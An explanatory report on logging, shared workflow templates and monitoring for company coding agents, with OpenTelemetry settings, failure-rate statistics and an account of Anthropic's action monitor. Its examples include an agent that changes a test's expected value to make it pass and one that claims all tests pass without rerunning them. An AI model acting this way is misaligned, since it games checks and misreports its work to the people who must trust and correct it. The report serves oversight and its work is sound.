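# Telemetry, Standard Workflows and Monitoring for Coding Agents in Engineering Organisations

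## What are self-built agent workflows, and which controls are at issue?

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files, edits code and runs commands until it stops or a person interrupts it. Earlier AI coding tools suggested the next line while a programmer typed. An agent takes a whole task described in ordinary language, such as moving a service to a new database, and works through it in many steps, with or without a person present.

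Engineers usually add their own setup to the agent a vendor ships. They write standing instructions, connect the agent to other systems, decide what it may do without asking, and script it to run while they are away. This setup is the engineer's agent workflow, and it can differ greatly even between two engineers who sit next to each other.

Their employer then has to decide how far to trust the output. One answer is to set up logging, shared workflow templates and monitoring before wide use. Salesforce, a business-software company with 15,000 engineers, for example, advises other companies to have "observable workflows" and a starting library of reusable skills in place before they scale.

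### The agent loop and the parts around it

A language model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request, such as opening a file or running a command. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool or the run reaches a limit on time, steps or money. OpenAI's *Building an AI-native engineering team* points out that the tools include compilers and test runners, so the agent can work from real error messages.

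Suppose a dozen tests in an engineer's test suite are failing and nobody has time to repair them. She writes a short script that runs the suite at eleven each night, lists the failures and starts an agent on each one with the instruction to make that test pass. The agent reads the test and the code it checks, makes an edit and runs the test. If the test still fails, the agent reads the error and tries again. When the test passes, or after forty attempts, the script saves the changes and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge them that a colleague can review in the morning.

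Some parts of her workflow are text for the model to read. At the start of a session, the harness loads an instruction file (AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex, CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code). Hers explains how to start the test database and forbids changes to the tests. Anthropic's *How to scale agentic coding across your engineering organization*, from October 2025, advises teams to keep this file in the project's repository so that everyone on the project inherits it. Skills are a more portable form of instruction. In May 2026 Salesforce described them as packaged, reusable capabilities that hold a team's context, naming conventions and working patterns.

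Engineers also connect agents to outside tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other programs and data. OpenAI's guide suggests giving agents access to design tools and logging systems this way. An agent can also hand work to sub-agents, each with a narrower task and its own context. Our engineer might have one sub-agent review every fix that another has made. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports on a talk by Clement Pang, who had spent six months building an open-source system for running many agents. Pang found that reviewing agents that could not see the earlier discussion regularly spotted an option the original agent had never considered.

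The remaining parts are ordinary code. Permissions set which files and commands the agent may use without asking. Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at fixed moments, such as a formatter after every edit. Scripts start agents from other programs, as the nightly job does, and handle related chores. For example, engineers in Anthropic's pilot groups write custom commands for database migrations and wrappers that log the agent in to third-party tools.

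The line in the instruction file that forbids changes to the tests is a text request, which the model may fail to follow. A hook that rejects any edit in the test folder is code that runs whatever the model outputs. But if the hook covers only the file-editing tool, an agent that can run arbitrary commands can still use one to change the same file.

### How widely engineers use agents

The largest published count of agents comes from Anthropic, which makes the models. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which reports on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Few other organisations are likely to run close to that many. Salesforce, which is closer to an ordinary large software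 company, reports that merged pull requests per developer were 88.1% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier.

Most stretches of agent work are still short, but the longest have grown. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives Anthropic's figures for how long Claude Code works before it returns to a person. The median is around 45 seconds and has hardly changed. Between October 2025 and January 2026, however, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The nightly test-fixer is one of these long runs that nobody watches.

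Such runs become more worthwhile as models become more capable. METR, a research organisation that measures which tasks AI models can complete, found in August 2025 that leading models had about an even chance of completing a task of 2 hours and 17 minutes, a figure that OpenAI's guide quotes. By mid-2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cited a METR result of "at least" 16 hours for the company's Claude Mythos Preview, near the top of what METR's tasks can measure. Both figures are the time a skilled person would need for the task, not the time the model runs. At an even chance of success, about half of attempts fail, and someone has to catch those failures.

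It is harder to measure how engineers arrive at their workflows. Temporal, which sells software for running long automated processes, surveyed 550 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Britain. Its *State of Development 2026* (2026) opens with the conclusion that everyone is working out their own way with agents, "mostly alone and often guessing". Temporal has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Salesforce, which has no such product to sell to its own engineers, gives a compatible account.

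As agent use grew at Salesforce, engineers needed to track the progress of many agents at once, keep unattended sessions on course and catch problems without watching constantly. No vendor offered quite what they needed, so a group of them wrote their own orchestration layer, a program that starts, coordinates and supervises other agents, and spread it across the organisation. Management neither prescribed the tool nor funded it through a special programme. Salesforce presents this as a story about culture, but it also shows that a self-built tool can provide control, because this one became a shared means of supervising agents.

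### Three controls, and two restrictions that work unwatched

Telemetry means structured records of what agents did, which software collects automatically and sends to a place the organisation controls. The nightly script may well leave a transcript on the engineer's laptop. That is a log, but her employer can't search it, and it disappears with the laptop. (What such records should contain, and how to collect them, is a subject of its own.)

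A shared workflow template is a versioned agent workflow that has an owner and that many engineers use. If six colleagues copy the test-fixing script, the seven scripts soon diverge. The script becomes a template when somebody maintains one copy, numbers its versions and passes corrections on to everyone who runs it. Salesforce's curated library of skills for its own engineers partly fits this definition. So does a platform at the email-security firm Abnormal AI, although its agents investigate emails rather than write code. The firm's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* describes a common catalogue from which teams assemble agents, where an improvement to one item reaches every agent that uses it.

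Monitoring is the review of telemetry by rules, models or people to find and act on problems, either during a run or afterwards. Anthropic does both. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August 2026 the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, which works out at over 21,000 blocks. A separate system examines activity afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and sends about 50 of them to people. These figures show how much the monitoring covers, but not how many harmful actions got through.

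Access limits and sandboxes are a different kind of control. An access limit determines which repositories, databases and passwords the agent's account can reach. A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, where the agent's commands run, so that a destructive command destroys only a copy. Both restrict an agent whether or not anyone is watching. If the nightly job has no password for the customer database, it can't log in to that database, even if nothing is logged or reviewed.

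Practitioners often recommend all of these together. In IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026), Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne lists limits on an agent's blast radius (how much damage one wrong action can do) alongside visibility, monitoring and traceability. This is sensible advice, but a company that adopts the whole package and has few accidents can't easily tell which controls helped, so its record is weak evidence for any one of them. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) summarises a talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang on ChatGPT's advertising product, which Codex agents built with no human-written code. The safeguards it names are layered testing, sandboxes and reviews of pull requests in batches, none of which is telemetry, a shared template or monitoring of agent activity.

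Templates blur the boundary further, since a template can apply a sandbox setting or narrow permissions for everyone who uses it. The sandbox then contains the damage, while the template switches the sandbox on for four hundred engineers.

### What a control can do about a failure

Suppose that on the third night the agent can't fix a test of how invoices round currency amounts, so it changes the expected value until the test passes. OpenAI's guide warns of a similar problem, telling engineers to check that model-written tests contain no shortcuts or empty stubs.

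A control can prevent such a failure, detect it, limit the damage or explain it afterwards. A hook can prevent it by rejecting the edit to the test. A rule can detect it by flagging every overnight pull request that touches a test file. Releasing the new code to one customer in a hundred limits the damage. When the complaints about invoices arrive two weeks later, a trace (a set of linked records showing which step caused which) can explain the failure by leading from the faulty line back to the run, the instruction and the edit.

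| Control | Prevents | Detects | Limits damage | Explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | No | Only if someone or something reads it | No | Yes; its main use |
| Shared workflow template | Yes, where it carries a working hook or check | Where it includes a test or review step | Through the permissions or sandbox it carries | Partly: the version shows which rules applied |
| Monitoring | If it reviews actions before they run | Yes | If it stops a run early | Partly, through the reviewer's findings |
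| Access limit | Yes, for anything outside the limit | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Sandbox | No; the bad edit still happens inside it | No | Yes | No |

Which column applies also depends on what counts as the failure. A colleague who notices the altered test the next morning has detected the failure if it is the altered test itself, but has prevented it if it is a wrong invoice. The usual measure in software engineering, the change failure rate, uses the later point. It is the share of changes to production that cause a failure needing a fix or a rollback.

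### Three claims that can come apart

The argument for putting the controls first combines three claims, and evidence for one of them does not automatically support the others.

One claim, that an organisation without the controls cannot know how often its agents' work fails, is too strong if taken literally. A company with decent deployment and incident records already knows its overall change failure rate, but not the agents' share. Suppose a company ships 1,000 changes in a month, 400 of them written by agents, and 30 of the 1,000 cause failures, a rate of 3%. If the records don't show which changes agents wrote, all 30 failures might come from agents' changes, or none might, so the agents' failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 7.5%. The company probably doesn't know that agents wrote 400 of the changes either. Labelling each agent-written change would provide much of the missing information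 and cost far less than full telemetry. It would not cover runs that an engineer threw away, or commands that an agent ran directly against a live system, because neither leaves a change to label.

Another claim is that the controls lower the failure rate. Records can help do this only if somebody reads them and changes something as a result. The measured rate may even rise in the first months of telemetry, as the organisation finds failures it used to miss. A fair test would compare similar teams with and without the controls, keeping the models, tasks and sandboxes the same. But companies seldom change one thing at a time. In the months before its May 2026 post, for example, Salesforce standardised on a single agent, removed limits on how much its engineers could use it, and built security guardrails into its workflows.

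The last claim is that the controls must be in place before wide use. It could be false even if the controls worked perfectly, because a company might lose little by adding them later. Defending it requires showing that the damage done or the records lost in the meantime would be worse than the delay. Salesforce's experience is mixed evidence. It advises building the foundation before scaling, but by its own account the orchestration layer came about while use was already growing. It also began with a 30-day pilot of about 44 teams and just over 200 engineers. Anthropic similarly suggests starting with 20 to 50 developers, and Yang advised gradual adoption. Starting small limits the damage from early mistakes even without telemetry, so a careful rollout that goes well may succeed because it is small.

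## Why is it hard to trust results when every engineer runs a different workflow?

The nightly test-fixer has run 75 times in two and a half months, and none of its changes has caused trouble, so its owner trusts it with some reason. A colleague has written his own script for the same job, with a different model, different instructions and permission to edit the tests. Their employer can learn very little about his script from her 75 trouble-free runs, which are also weaker evidence that her own script is reliable than she probably thinks.

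### How much a clean record proves

If a workflow runs n times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it assumes that the runs are independent and that each fails with the same probability p. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, np is about 3 at the bound, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

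For 75 runs with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4%. The true rate may well be zero, but 75 runs are too few to rule out one failure in every thirty.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of such a record if 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 74% |
| 75 | 4% | 47% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically none |

The last column matters when engineers recommend their setups to each other. If forty engineers each had a workflow that failed on average once in a hundred runs, about 19 of them would still have seen no failures after 75 runs. Those engineers would probably be the most persuasive.

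Researchers use the same arithmetic to plan experiments on coding agents. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of whether agents load the skill that fits a task. Before the main trials, each skill must succeed in all 60 preliminary trials, which is just enough to put the lower bound on its success rate above 95%. Even this fairly modest claim requires 60 repeats of one task with one model in one harness.

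Suppose forty engineers each complete 75 runs, for a total of 3,000, and see no failures. If they all used one workflow, the upper bound on its failure rate would fall to 0.1%. If each used a different workflow, that bound would apply only to the average failure rate across the forty. One workflow could fail 4% of the time while the others never failed, and the average would still be 0.1%. Each engineer therefore has only her own 75 runs as evidence about her workflow.

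### How much workflows really differ

Several experiments suggest that workflows often don't differ enough to matter, at least in how many tasks they complete. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and, unlike most earlier comparisons, also repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which covers three models in three harnesses, the task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

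Particular combinations differed far more. OpenCode, an open-source harness, scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with one of Liu and Han's models, but 14 points above one of them with another model. The deficit probably arose because OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, and all but one of them failed. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed only how a harness shortens old tool results and responds to stalled work. When there was little room for the conversation, these changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. Engineers are unlikely to mention details like these when describing their workflow to a colleague.

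Benchmarks also leave out much of what engineers vary, such as passwords, permissions and checks before a merge. These probably affect the damage from a failure more than the number of tasks an agent completes. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that even ordinary harnesses each had their own pattern of failures, which recurred with both models tested, although pass rates differed by no more than 8 points. An organisation can perhaps use one workflow's success rate as a rough estimate for another that uses the same model, but it has much less reason to expect the same failures.

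A few trial runs will not show which workflow is better. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times under fixed settings. Scores varied more within a typical pairing than the average scores varied across the six pairings. When pairings were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data, including the seven with the highest scores. An engineer who briefly tried several setups and kept the most impressive one could easily have based that choice on a run that broke the rules.

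### What an overall failure rate hides

Runs can be pooled only if they are close to repeats of the same thing. The tasks have to be comparable, and the 32% in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* suggests that comparable tasks matter more than the choice of harness. Three thousand clean repairs of small tests are weak evidence of how a database migration will go. Working on the same dozen tests for 75 nights gives fewer than 75 independent trials. Somebody must also notice and record the failures, because a run that nobody checked looks the same as a good one.

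The model and the template version should stay the same too, which is difficult when the harness changes. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, found that five open-source harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. At those rates, the test-fixer's 75 nights would span about 16 to 190 releases. They also tested 35 successive releases of one harness with a fixed model and found no significant improvement in solved tasks, although token use nearly doubled. Pooling runs across routine releases may therefore be reasonable, but the test used only 50 tasks, too few to reveal a small change.

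When these conditions fail, the pooled figure can be badly misleading. If 39 of the 40 workflows never fail and one fails 20% of the time, the company has 15 failures in 3,000 runs, or 0.5%. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to releasing software gradually, describes the same problem in web traffic. A new version that fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of them raises the overall error rate by 1 percentage point, which can go unnoticed among other errors. The fault becomes obvious once engineers split the errors by version.

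An organisation could split agent runs the same way if each run carried a label for its workflow. If a workflow fails 20% of the time, 15 labelled runs have about a 96% chance of including at least one failure. Without labels, the failures are scattered across the company's bug reports, and even the workflow's owner may not connect a wrong invoice with a script that ran two weeks earlier.

The 0.5% is still the correct failure rate for the current mix of workflows, but it is a poor forecast if the mix changes. If colleagues copy the bad workflow until it accounts for half of all runs, the overall failure rate rises to 10%, even though no workflow has become worse.

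### Why logs and templates need each other

When every engineer runs a different workflow, the company can't easily compare their logs, because each workflow may record success and failure differently. One may record success when the tests pass, another only when a colleague merges the change. A third may restart after every crash and never record a failure. Even if the company compared later outcomes, such as how many changes each engineer has to roll back, it would struggle to tell what caused any difference, because the workflows vary in model, instructions, tools and tasks all at once.

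A shared template removes many of those differences from the written instructions, but agents may not follow them. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, wrote automatic checks for instructions in the context files of open-source projects and applied them to commits that agents had made. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. These figures probably make agents' behaviour look more all-or-nothing than it is, because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and about a quarter had only one, so agents could only follow them every time or never. Even so, a company can't assume that its agents will follow every instruction in a shared template.

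Small differences in wording can also affect results. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), agents complied less often with conditional instructions than with direct commands or instructions that gave a reason. Two teams could therefore word the same policy differently in their templates and get different behaviour. Rules kept in a separate document may have no effect. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' rules for AI-written contributions. Without extra prompting, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

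Finished code often doesn't show whether an agent followed its instructions. Voria and colleagues give the example of an instruction to run the linter, a program that checks code for style and simple errors. If a file is tidy, the agent may have run the linter, or the model may have written tidy code without it. Similarly, an agent can complete a task without loading the skill meant for it, and Lee and colleagues point out that a trace can show whether it did. Without such records, 3,000 runs counted as using the template may include many in which the agent skipped the step meant to make them safe.

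### When the shared template is at fault

The drawback of a standard workflow is that a flaw in the shared template harms everyone's work on the same day, not just one engineer's. Separate workflows would rarely all break together. If forty engineers each do five runs a day and a new template version makes 20% of runs fail, the company has 40 failures by the first evening.

These workflows are less independent than they look, however, because many of them use the same vendor's harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three faulty changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another had a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour. The last limited the length of the model's messages and reduced the quality of its code. Any of these could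 have affected engineers with very different personal scripts.

The faults were harder to find because each change affected different users at different times. The combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation", and Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. The bug had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. A customer with one logged template would still have been affected, but would have had a better chance of seeing that many similar runs had got worse at once.

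The standard remedy for faults in the template itself is a canary release, in which the company gives the new version to a few users for a limited time and compares their results with everyone else's before releasing it more widely. If two of the 40 engineers have the faulty version, there are about two failures on the first day instead of 40. Google advises comparing the two groups over the same period. Comparing this week with last week would also pick up other changes, such as a run of harder tasks.

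Trial releases catch obvious faults but often miss rare ones. By the rule of three, two engineers with 75 clean runs each can rule out only failure rates above 2%. A fault that affects one run in 200 has almost a 50% chance of not appearing in those 150 runs. Google therefore recommends widening a release in stages. For coding agents, each stage should probably last until colleagues have reviewed the changes and some have reached production, because an altered test or a bad migration may look fine right after the run. The trial and comparison groups also should not share test databases or similar resources, because a bad version can damage the runs it is being compared with.

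### Changes behind an unchanged template

A company can gradually roll out only the changes it makes itself. Many templates specify the model by a short alias, such as "opus". According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, these aliases point to a recommended version and update over time. Every engineer may then get a new model while the template's version number stays the same. Putting the full model name in the template prevents this and lets the company try a new model on a few users first.

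According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a full model name guarantees the same weights, but the company may still change the surrounding systems that route requests, screen them for safety and select the model's output. These changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka argue more broadly that no team using a hosted model can hold its endpoint constant. An organisation could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but would then have to maintain it.

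The remaining option is to repeat a fixed set of tasks at regular intervals and look for a drop in performance. This takes more tasks than most teams would expect. Liu and Han calculate that comparing two runs over 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, and that detecting a difference of about 5 points four times in five takes 445 tasks. Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems its users had reported, and only a broader set exposed a 3% drop from the limit on message length. A team that reruns a few dozen tasks each morning would probably notice if its agents stopped working but miss a slight decline.

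## What should be logged about an agent's work, and how?

A company needs records of what each agent did so that it can compare workflows or find the run that caused a wrong invoice. Software teams already collect metrics, events and traces from ordinary programs, and the main coding agents now support all three.

### Metrics, events and traces

A metric is a number added up over time, such as how many commits an engineer's agents made today or how many tokens they used. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and vendors charge by the token.) Metrics take up little space and quickly show that something has changed. AWS's *Set up OpenTelemetry for OpenAI Codex* describes dashboards of Codex's token use, response times, tool calls and approvals. If spending doubles, you can see it on the dashboard, but you can't tell why from the total alone.

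An event is a timestamped record of one thing that happened, such as a command that failed at 14:04 after running for 21 seconds. Events can show who ran what and in what order.

A trace arranges the records of one task in a tree. Each record, called a span, has a start time, an end time and usually a parent. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes how Claude Code does this. Each prompt starts a tree, and the resulting model requests and tool calls are its branches. A tool call has separate branches for the wait for permission and the execution. If the agent hands work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's spans sit under the call that started it, so an investigator can see which sub-agent made an edit.

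### A common format that is still changing

Claude Code and Codex export their records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many monitoring products accept. Its conventions for generative AI give common fields fixed names, so "gen_ai.request.model" means the same thing whichever agent sent it. They cover spans, metrics and events for MCP and for programs that call models. According to the AI-infrastructure vendor TrueFoundry, the conventions also name the steps of an agent's work, such as planning and running a tool.

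These names may still change. The conventions have moved to their own repository, which existed by May 2026. TrueFoundry reports that the repository's status is still "Development", and recommends adopting the conventions but tracking which version is in use.

Claude Code follows the conventions only in part. It fills in the standard field for the model but not those for token use, and it counts input tokens differently. The standard count includes tokens read from or written to the vendor's cache of earlier text, but Claude Code's count leaves them out. If a request has 2,000 new tokens, 50,000 read from the cache and 3,000 written to it, Claude Code reports 2,000 input tokens, while the standard figure is 55,000. A dashboard that compared Claude Code's count with another agent's standard count could be wrong by a factor of about 27. Adding together Claude Code's separate counts of new tokens,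 cache reads and cache writes gives the standard figure.

Vendors also stop sending some records. Since version 2.1.312, Claude Code no longer sends its "safety event", which recorded cases such as a refused command, and no setting restores it. An alert that relied on this event would stop firing.

### What Claude Code sends and what it leaves out

Claude Code exports telemetry to a company's own systems only after someone turns the export on. It then exports eight metrics: sessions, lines of code changed, pull requests, commits, cost, tokens, decisions to accept or reject an edit, and active time. It also exports events, which include prompts, replies, model requests, tool calls and permission decisions, among others. By default, it sends metrics every 60 seconds and events every five seconds. Traces are in beta and must be turned on separately.

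The default records contain almost no content. A prompt event records the prompt's length but not its text, and a command event records whether the command succeeded but not which command was run. Five options add the missing content.

| Option | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | The text of prompts |
| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | The text of the model's replies |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Commands, file paths, other tool inputs, full error messages and the real names of custom skills |
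| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | File contents and command output, in traces only |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Every request to the model and every reply, including the whole conversation but not the model's extended thinking |

The option that logs prompt text also logs reply text, unless an administrator explicitly sets the reply option to 0.

Other tools commonly omit content by default too. For example, OpenTelemetry's Python add-on for OpenAI's models records prompts and replies only if users turn this on (Greptime, 2026).

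The main reason for caution is that logged content can include secrets. If an agent runs a command containing a database password, `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` sends the whole command to the log, where anyone with access can read the password. Anthropic therefore advises companies to use this option only if they have approved the receiving system for such material.

Raw requests also take up a lot of storage, because each one contains the whole conversation so far. If each step adds 5 KB, a run of 40 steps produces a 200 KB transcript, but its requests grow from 5 KB to 200 KB and total 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 4,100 KB, about 20 times as much. In general, the requests from a run of n steps take up about (n + 1)/2 times as much storage as its transcript. Claude Code can cut off each logged request at 60 KB, which would shorten every request from the 13th onwards in this example, or write the full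 requests to files that the company collects separately.

### How administrators enforce the export

Administrators can turn on telemetry for everyone through managed settings, which override a developer's own. They also enter the address of the company's collector, the server that receives the records. Claude Code then removes any other address a developer has set, so developers can't redirect the records.

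Even when managed settings fix the address that records are sent to, a developer may still be able to stop the records from being sent. Separate settings select which kinds of record to export, and a developer can set one of these to "none" unless the managed settings include it too. A project's own settings file can also switch off a kind of record this way, although it can't turn telemetry on or choose where it goes.

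An export can also fail by accident. Some companies use a script to supply the login details for the collector, and if that script breaks, the collector receives nothing from the session until the script is fixed. In the collector's records, a broken export looks the same as an engineer being away from work. A company could compare its list of licence holders with the people whose sessions appear in its records, and ask about any differences.

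Codex's export is also off by default, and Vaughan's *Codex CLI Enterprise Observability* (2026) describes a managed file that prevents developers from disabling or redirecting the export. The *Codex CLI Configuration Guide* from Span, an analytics vendor, warns that sessions already running keep their old settings until restarted. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex hides prompt text by default but includes a snippet of each tool's output. This makes its default records more useful for finding out why a command failed, but also more likely to contain secrets.

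### One session in three kinds of record

Suppose an engineer asks Claude Code to make discount codes expire at midnight in the customer's time zone. At 14:02 the agent edits the file that handles discounts. At 14:04 it runs `npm test`, and one test fails. It edits the file again at 14:05 but doesn't rerun the tests. At 14:06 it replies, "Discount codes now expire at local midnight, and all tests pass."

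| Step | Cost dashboard | Event log with default settings | Full trace with contents, plus the reply event |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edit | Some lines changed | An edit succeeded | Which file changed, and how |
| Failing test | Slightly more tokens | A command failed after 21 seconds | `npm test` failed |
| Second edit | More lines changed | An edit succeeded | Which file changed, and how |
| No new test | Nothing | No command ran after the edit | No test ran after the last edit |
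| Report of completion | A session that cost 40 cents | A reply of 64 characters | The claim that all tests pass |

The dashboard would look almost the same if the agent had tested its second edit. It might look slightly worse, because the extra test run would have used more tokens.

The default event log is useful even though it omits content. For example, it can show that a command failed, an edit followed and no other command ran, which is enough reason for somebody to look at the session. But the failed command could have been an attempt to install a package rather than a test. Even with its default settings, the beta trace records the program's name, such as "npm", but only the tool details distinguish `npm install` from `npm test`.

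A full trace still has gaps. Claude Code saves a tool's output in the trace only when the call returns without an error, so the output of the failing test is probably missing. The error message or the raw requests may contain it. The agent could also have run `npm test | tail`, which shows only the last lines of the output. By default, the shell then reports whether `tail` succeeded, so the log would probably record the failed tests as a success.

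The trace shows that the agent had no test result to support its claim. The second edit may well have fixed the problem, but somebody has to run the tests to find out.

### Following a failure back to its origin

Three weeks later, customers complain that their discount codes expire a day early. To find out how this happened, the company needs a chain of links from the incident to the session and its setup.

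| Link | Usual source | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Incident to deployment | Incident report | Nobody notes which release was live |
| Deployment to commit | Release records | The release contains dozens of commits |
| Commit to review | Pull request | The merge replaces the original commits with a new one |
| Commit to session | Claude Code's event for the commit | The engineer commits the code herself |
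| Session to person | Email address on each event | The agent uses an API key or a shared account |
| Session to model version | Model name on each request | The session used several models |
| Session to template version | A label that the company adds | The template doesn't set the label |

Claude Code's own records can link a session to a commit, but to nothing after it. The event includes the commit's identifier only if the agent made the commit and the company has turned on tool details. If the engineer committed the discount change by hand, the records don't link that commit to the session. A shared template could avoid this by including the session's identifier in every commit message and pull request.

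The template version needs a label too, because Claude Code has no standard field for it. A company can add one, such as "template.version=14", to everything a session sends. If any of these custom labels contains a space, Claude Code leaves all of them off its events without reporting an error. If a company packages its template as a plugin and turns on tool details, an event at the start of each session can instead include the plugin's name and version.

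The model name is easier, because Claude Code records it for every request. These records also show the day an alias such as "opus" began to point to a new version.

Each link must also be kept long enough to be useful. By default, Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 30 days. If nobody noticed the discount error until the sixth week, the company would have only what its collector had kept. With the default settings, those records would include neither the prompt nor the reply.

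### Activity that sends nothing

The nightly test-fixer exports telemetry if it starts Claude Code on a machine with the right settings, because unattended runs can export the same records as interactive ones. If its owner rewrites it to call the model directly, it exports no telemetry unless she adds it herself. The company also will not see work she does through a personal account on her own laptop.

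Even approved products have gaps in their telemetry. Claude Code sessions in the cloud don't read the settings file on an engineer's computer, so administrators must configure telemetry for them elsewhere. When staff call on Claude from a Slack channel, it works under an identity shared by the whole organisation, and the usual fields don't identify who made the request. In April 2026, *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that Codex sent no telemetry when it ran as an MCP server, a mode in which other programs can call it. OpenAI also warns that if an engineer runs the Codex command-line tool with network access turned off, its records can't reach the collector.

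A failure rate can be almost meaningless when telemetry misses some runs. If telemetry covers 70% of runs and 1% of those fail, the failure rate for all runs could be anywhere from 0.7% to 30.7%. The true figure is probably far below 30.7%, but the missing runs are unlikely to resemble the rest, because many will come from self-built tools that nobody else has reviewed.

A company can partly measure its telemetry's coverage by comparing the tokens recorded there with the tokens on the vendor's bill. If the bill shows 10 billion tokens and the telemetry shows 7 billion, the telemetry is missing 30% of the use on company accounts. This comparison can't detect use on personal accounts, which appears in neither figure.

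The other way to improve coverage is to collect records somewhere else, such as at a gateway, a server that passes requests from the company's tools to the model vendor. Security software on each machine can also record which programs run, which files they change and which servers they contact.

| Where records are collected | What they include | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent | Tool calls, permission decisions, errors | Agents that have no telemetry or have it switched off |
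| At a gateway | Requests and replies from every tool that uses the gateway | Personal accounts, and anything not sent to the model |
| On the machine | Commands, file changes and connections from any program | Cloud sessions, the prompt, and often whether a person or an agent ran the command |

A gateway is probably the best way to cover self-built scripts. If the company keeps its vendor keys on the gateway and gives engineers no others, every script that uses a company account has to go through it. The gateway can also record most of what an agent did, because each request includes the results of earlier tool calls. But it can't record the permission prompts on the engineer's screen, or the result of the last command if the run stops before the next request.

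Matching the gateway's records with the agent's is useful, and Claude Code can attach a trace identifier to its requests for this purpose. By default, it doesn't attach the identifier to requests that go through a company's own proxy, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise, so administrators have to turn this on. When tracing is active and requests go straight to Anthropic, the commands that Claude Code runs also receive the identifier. Software on the machine could then use the identifier to distinguish the agent's commands from the engineer's.

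Machine-level records are the hardest to bypass and the most intrusive. They capture agent use through a personal account on a company laptop, but also everything else the engineer does on that laptop. For most companies, it seems better to start with a gateway and the agent's own telemetry, and to add machine-level collection only where agents can reach something especially sensitive.

### Records about employees

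Records of an agent's work also contain information about the person using it. Claude Code includes the engineer's email address in its records when it has one, and its active-time metric separates time at the keyboard from time the agent spent working. Anthropic suggests alerts for high numbers of sessions from particular users. A manager could use these records to rank engineers by hours, commits and lines of code without reading any prompts.

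Leaving out the content protects what engineers write but not their working patterns. The collector can protect those too by deleting email addresses and keeping only team and session labels. A few people could hold the list that connects sessions to names and consult it only after an incident. Employment law in some countries may require such restrictions.

Even so, there is a good case for content-free records. They rarely contain passwords, take up less space and need fewer restrictions on who can read them. Engineers may also be less tempted to switch to personal accounts if they know nobody is collecting their prompts, which would improve coverage.

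Leaving content out of the records makes some questions unanswerable. In the discount session, the content-free records can't show that the failed command was a test or that the agent claimed the tests had passed. Security teams often want more content. In *feat(otel): safe tracing*, the Codex developer owenlin0 (2026) wrote that OpenAI's internal security logs are "intentionally content-rich", with tool arguments, outputs and sometimes what users wrote.

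A company can set different policies for different records, because Codex and Claude Code can both send logs, traces and metrics to different places. It could give every team a dashboard built from metrics, and send detailed logs to a store that only a few investigators can open. OpenAI advises limiting access and retention and, where possible, removing sensitive tool inputs and outputs before they reach storage. A filter that removes a password also protects the company if someone later breaks into the log store, but filters miss secrets in formats they weren't designed to detect.

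## What do session logs show that the agent's own report does not?

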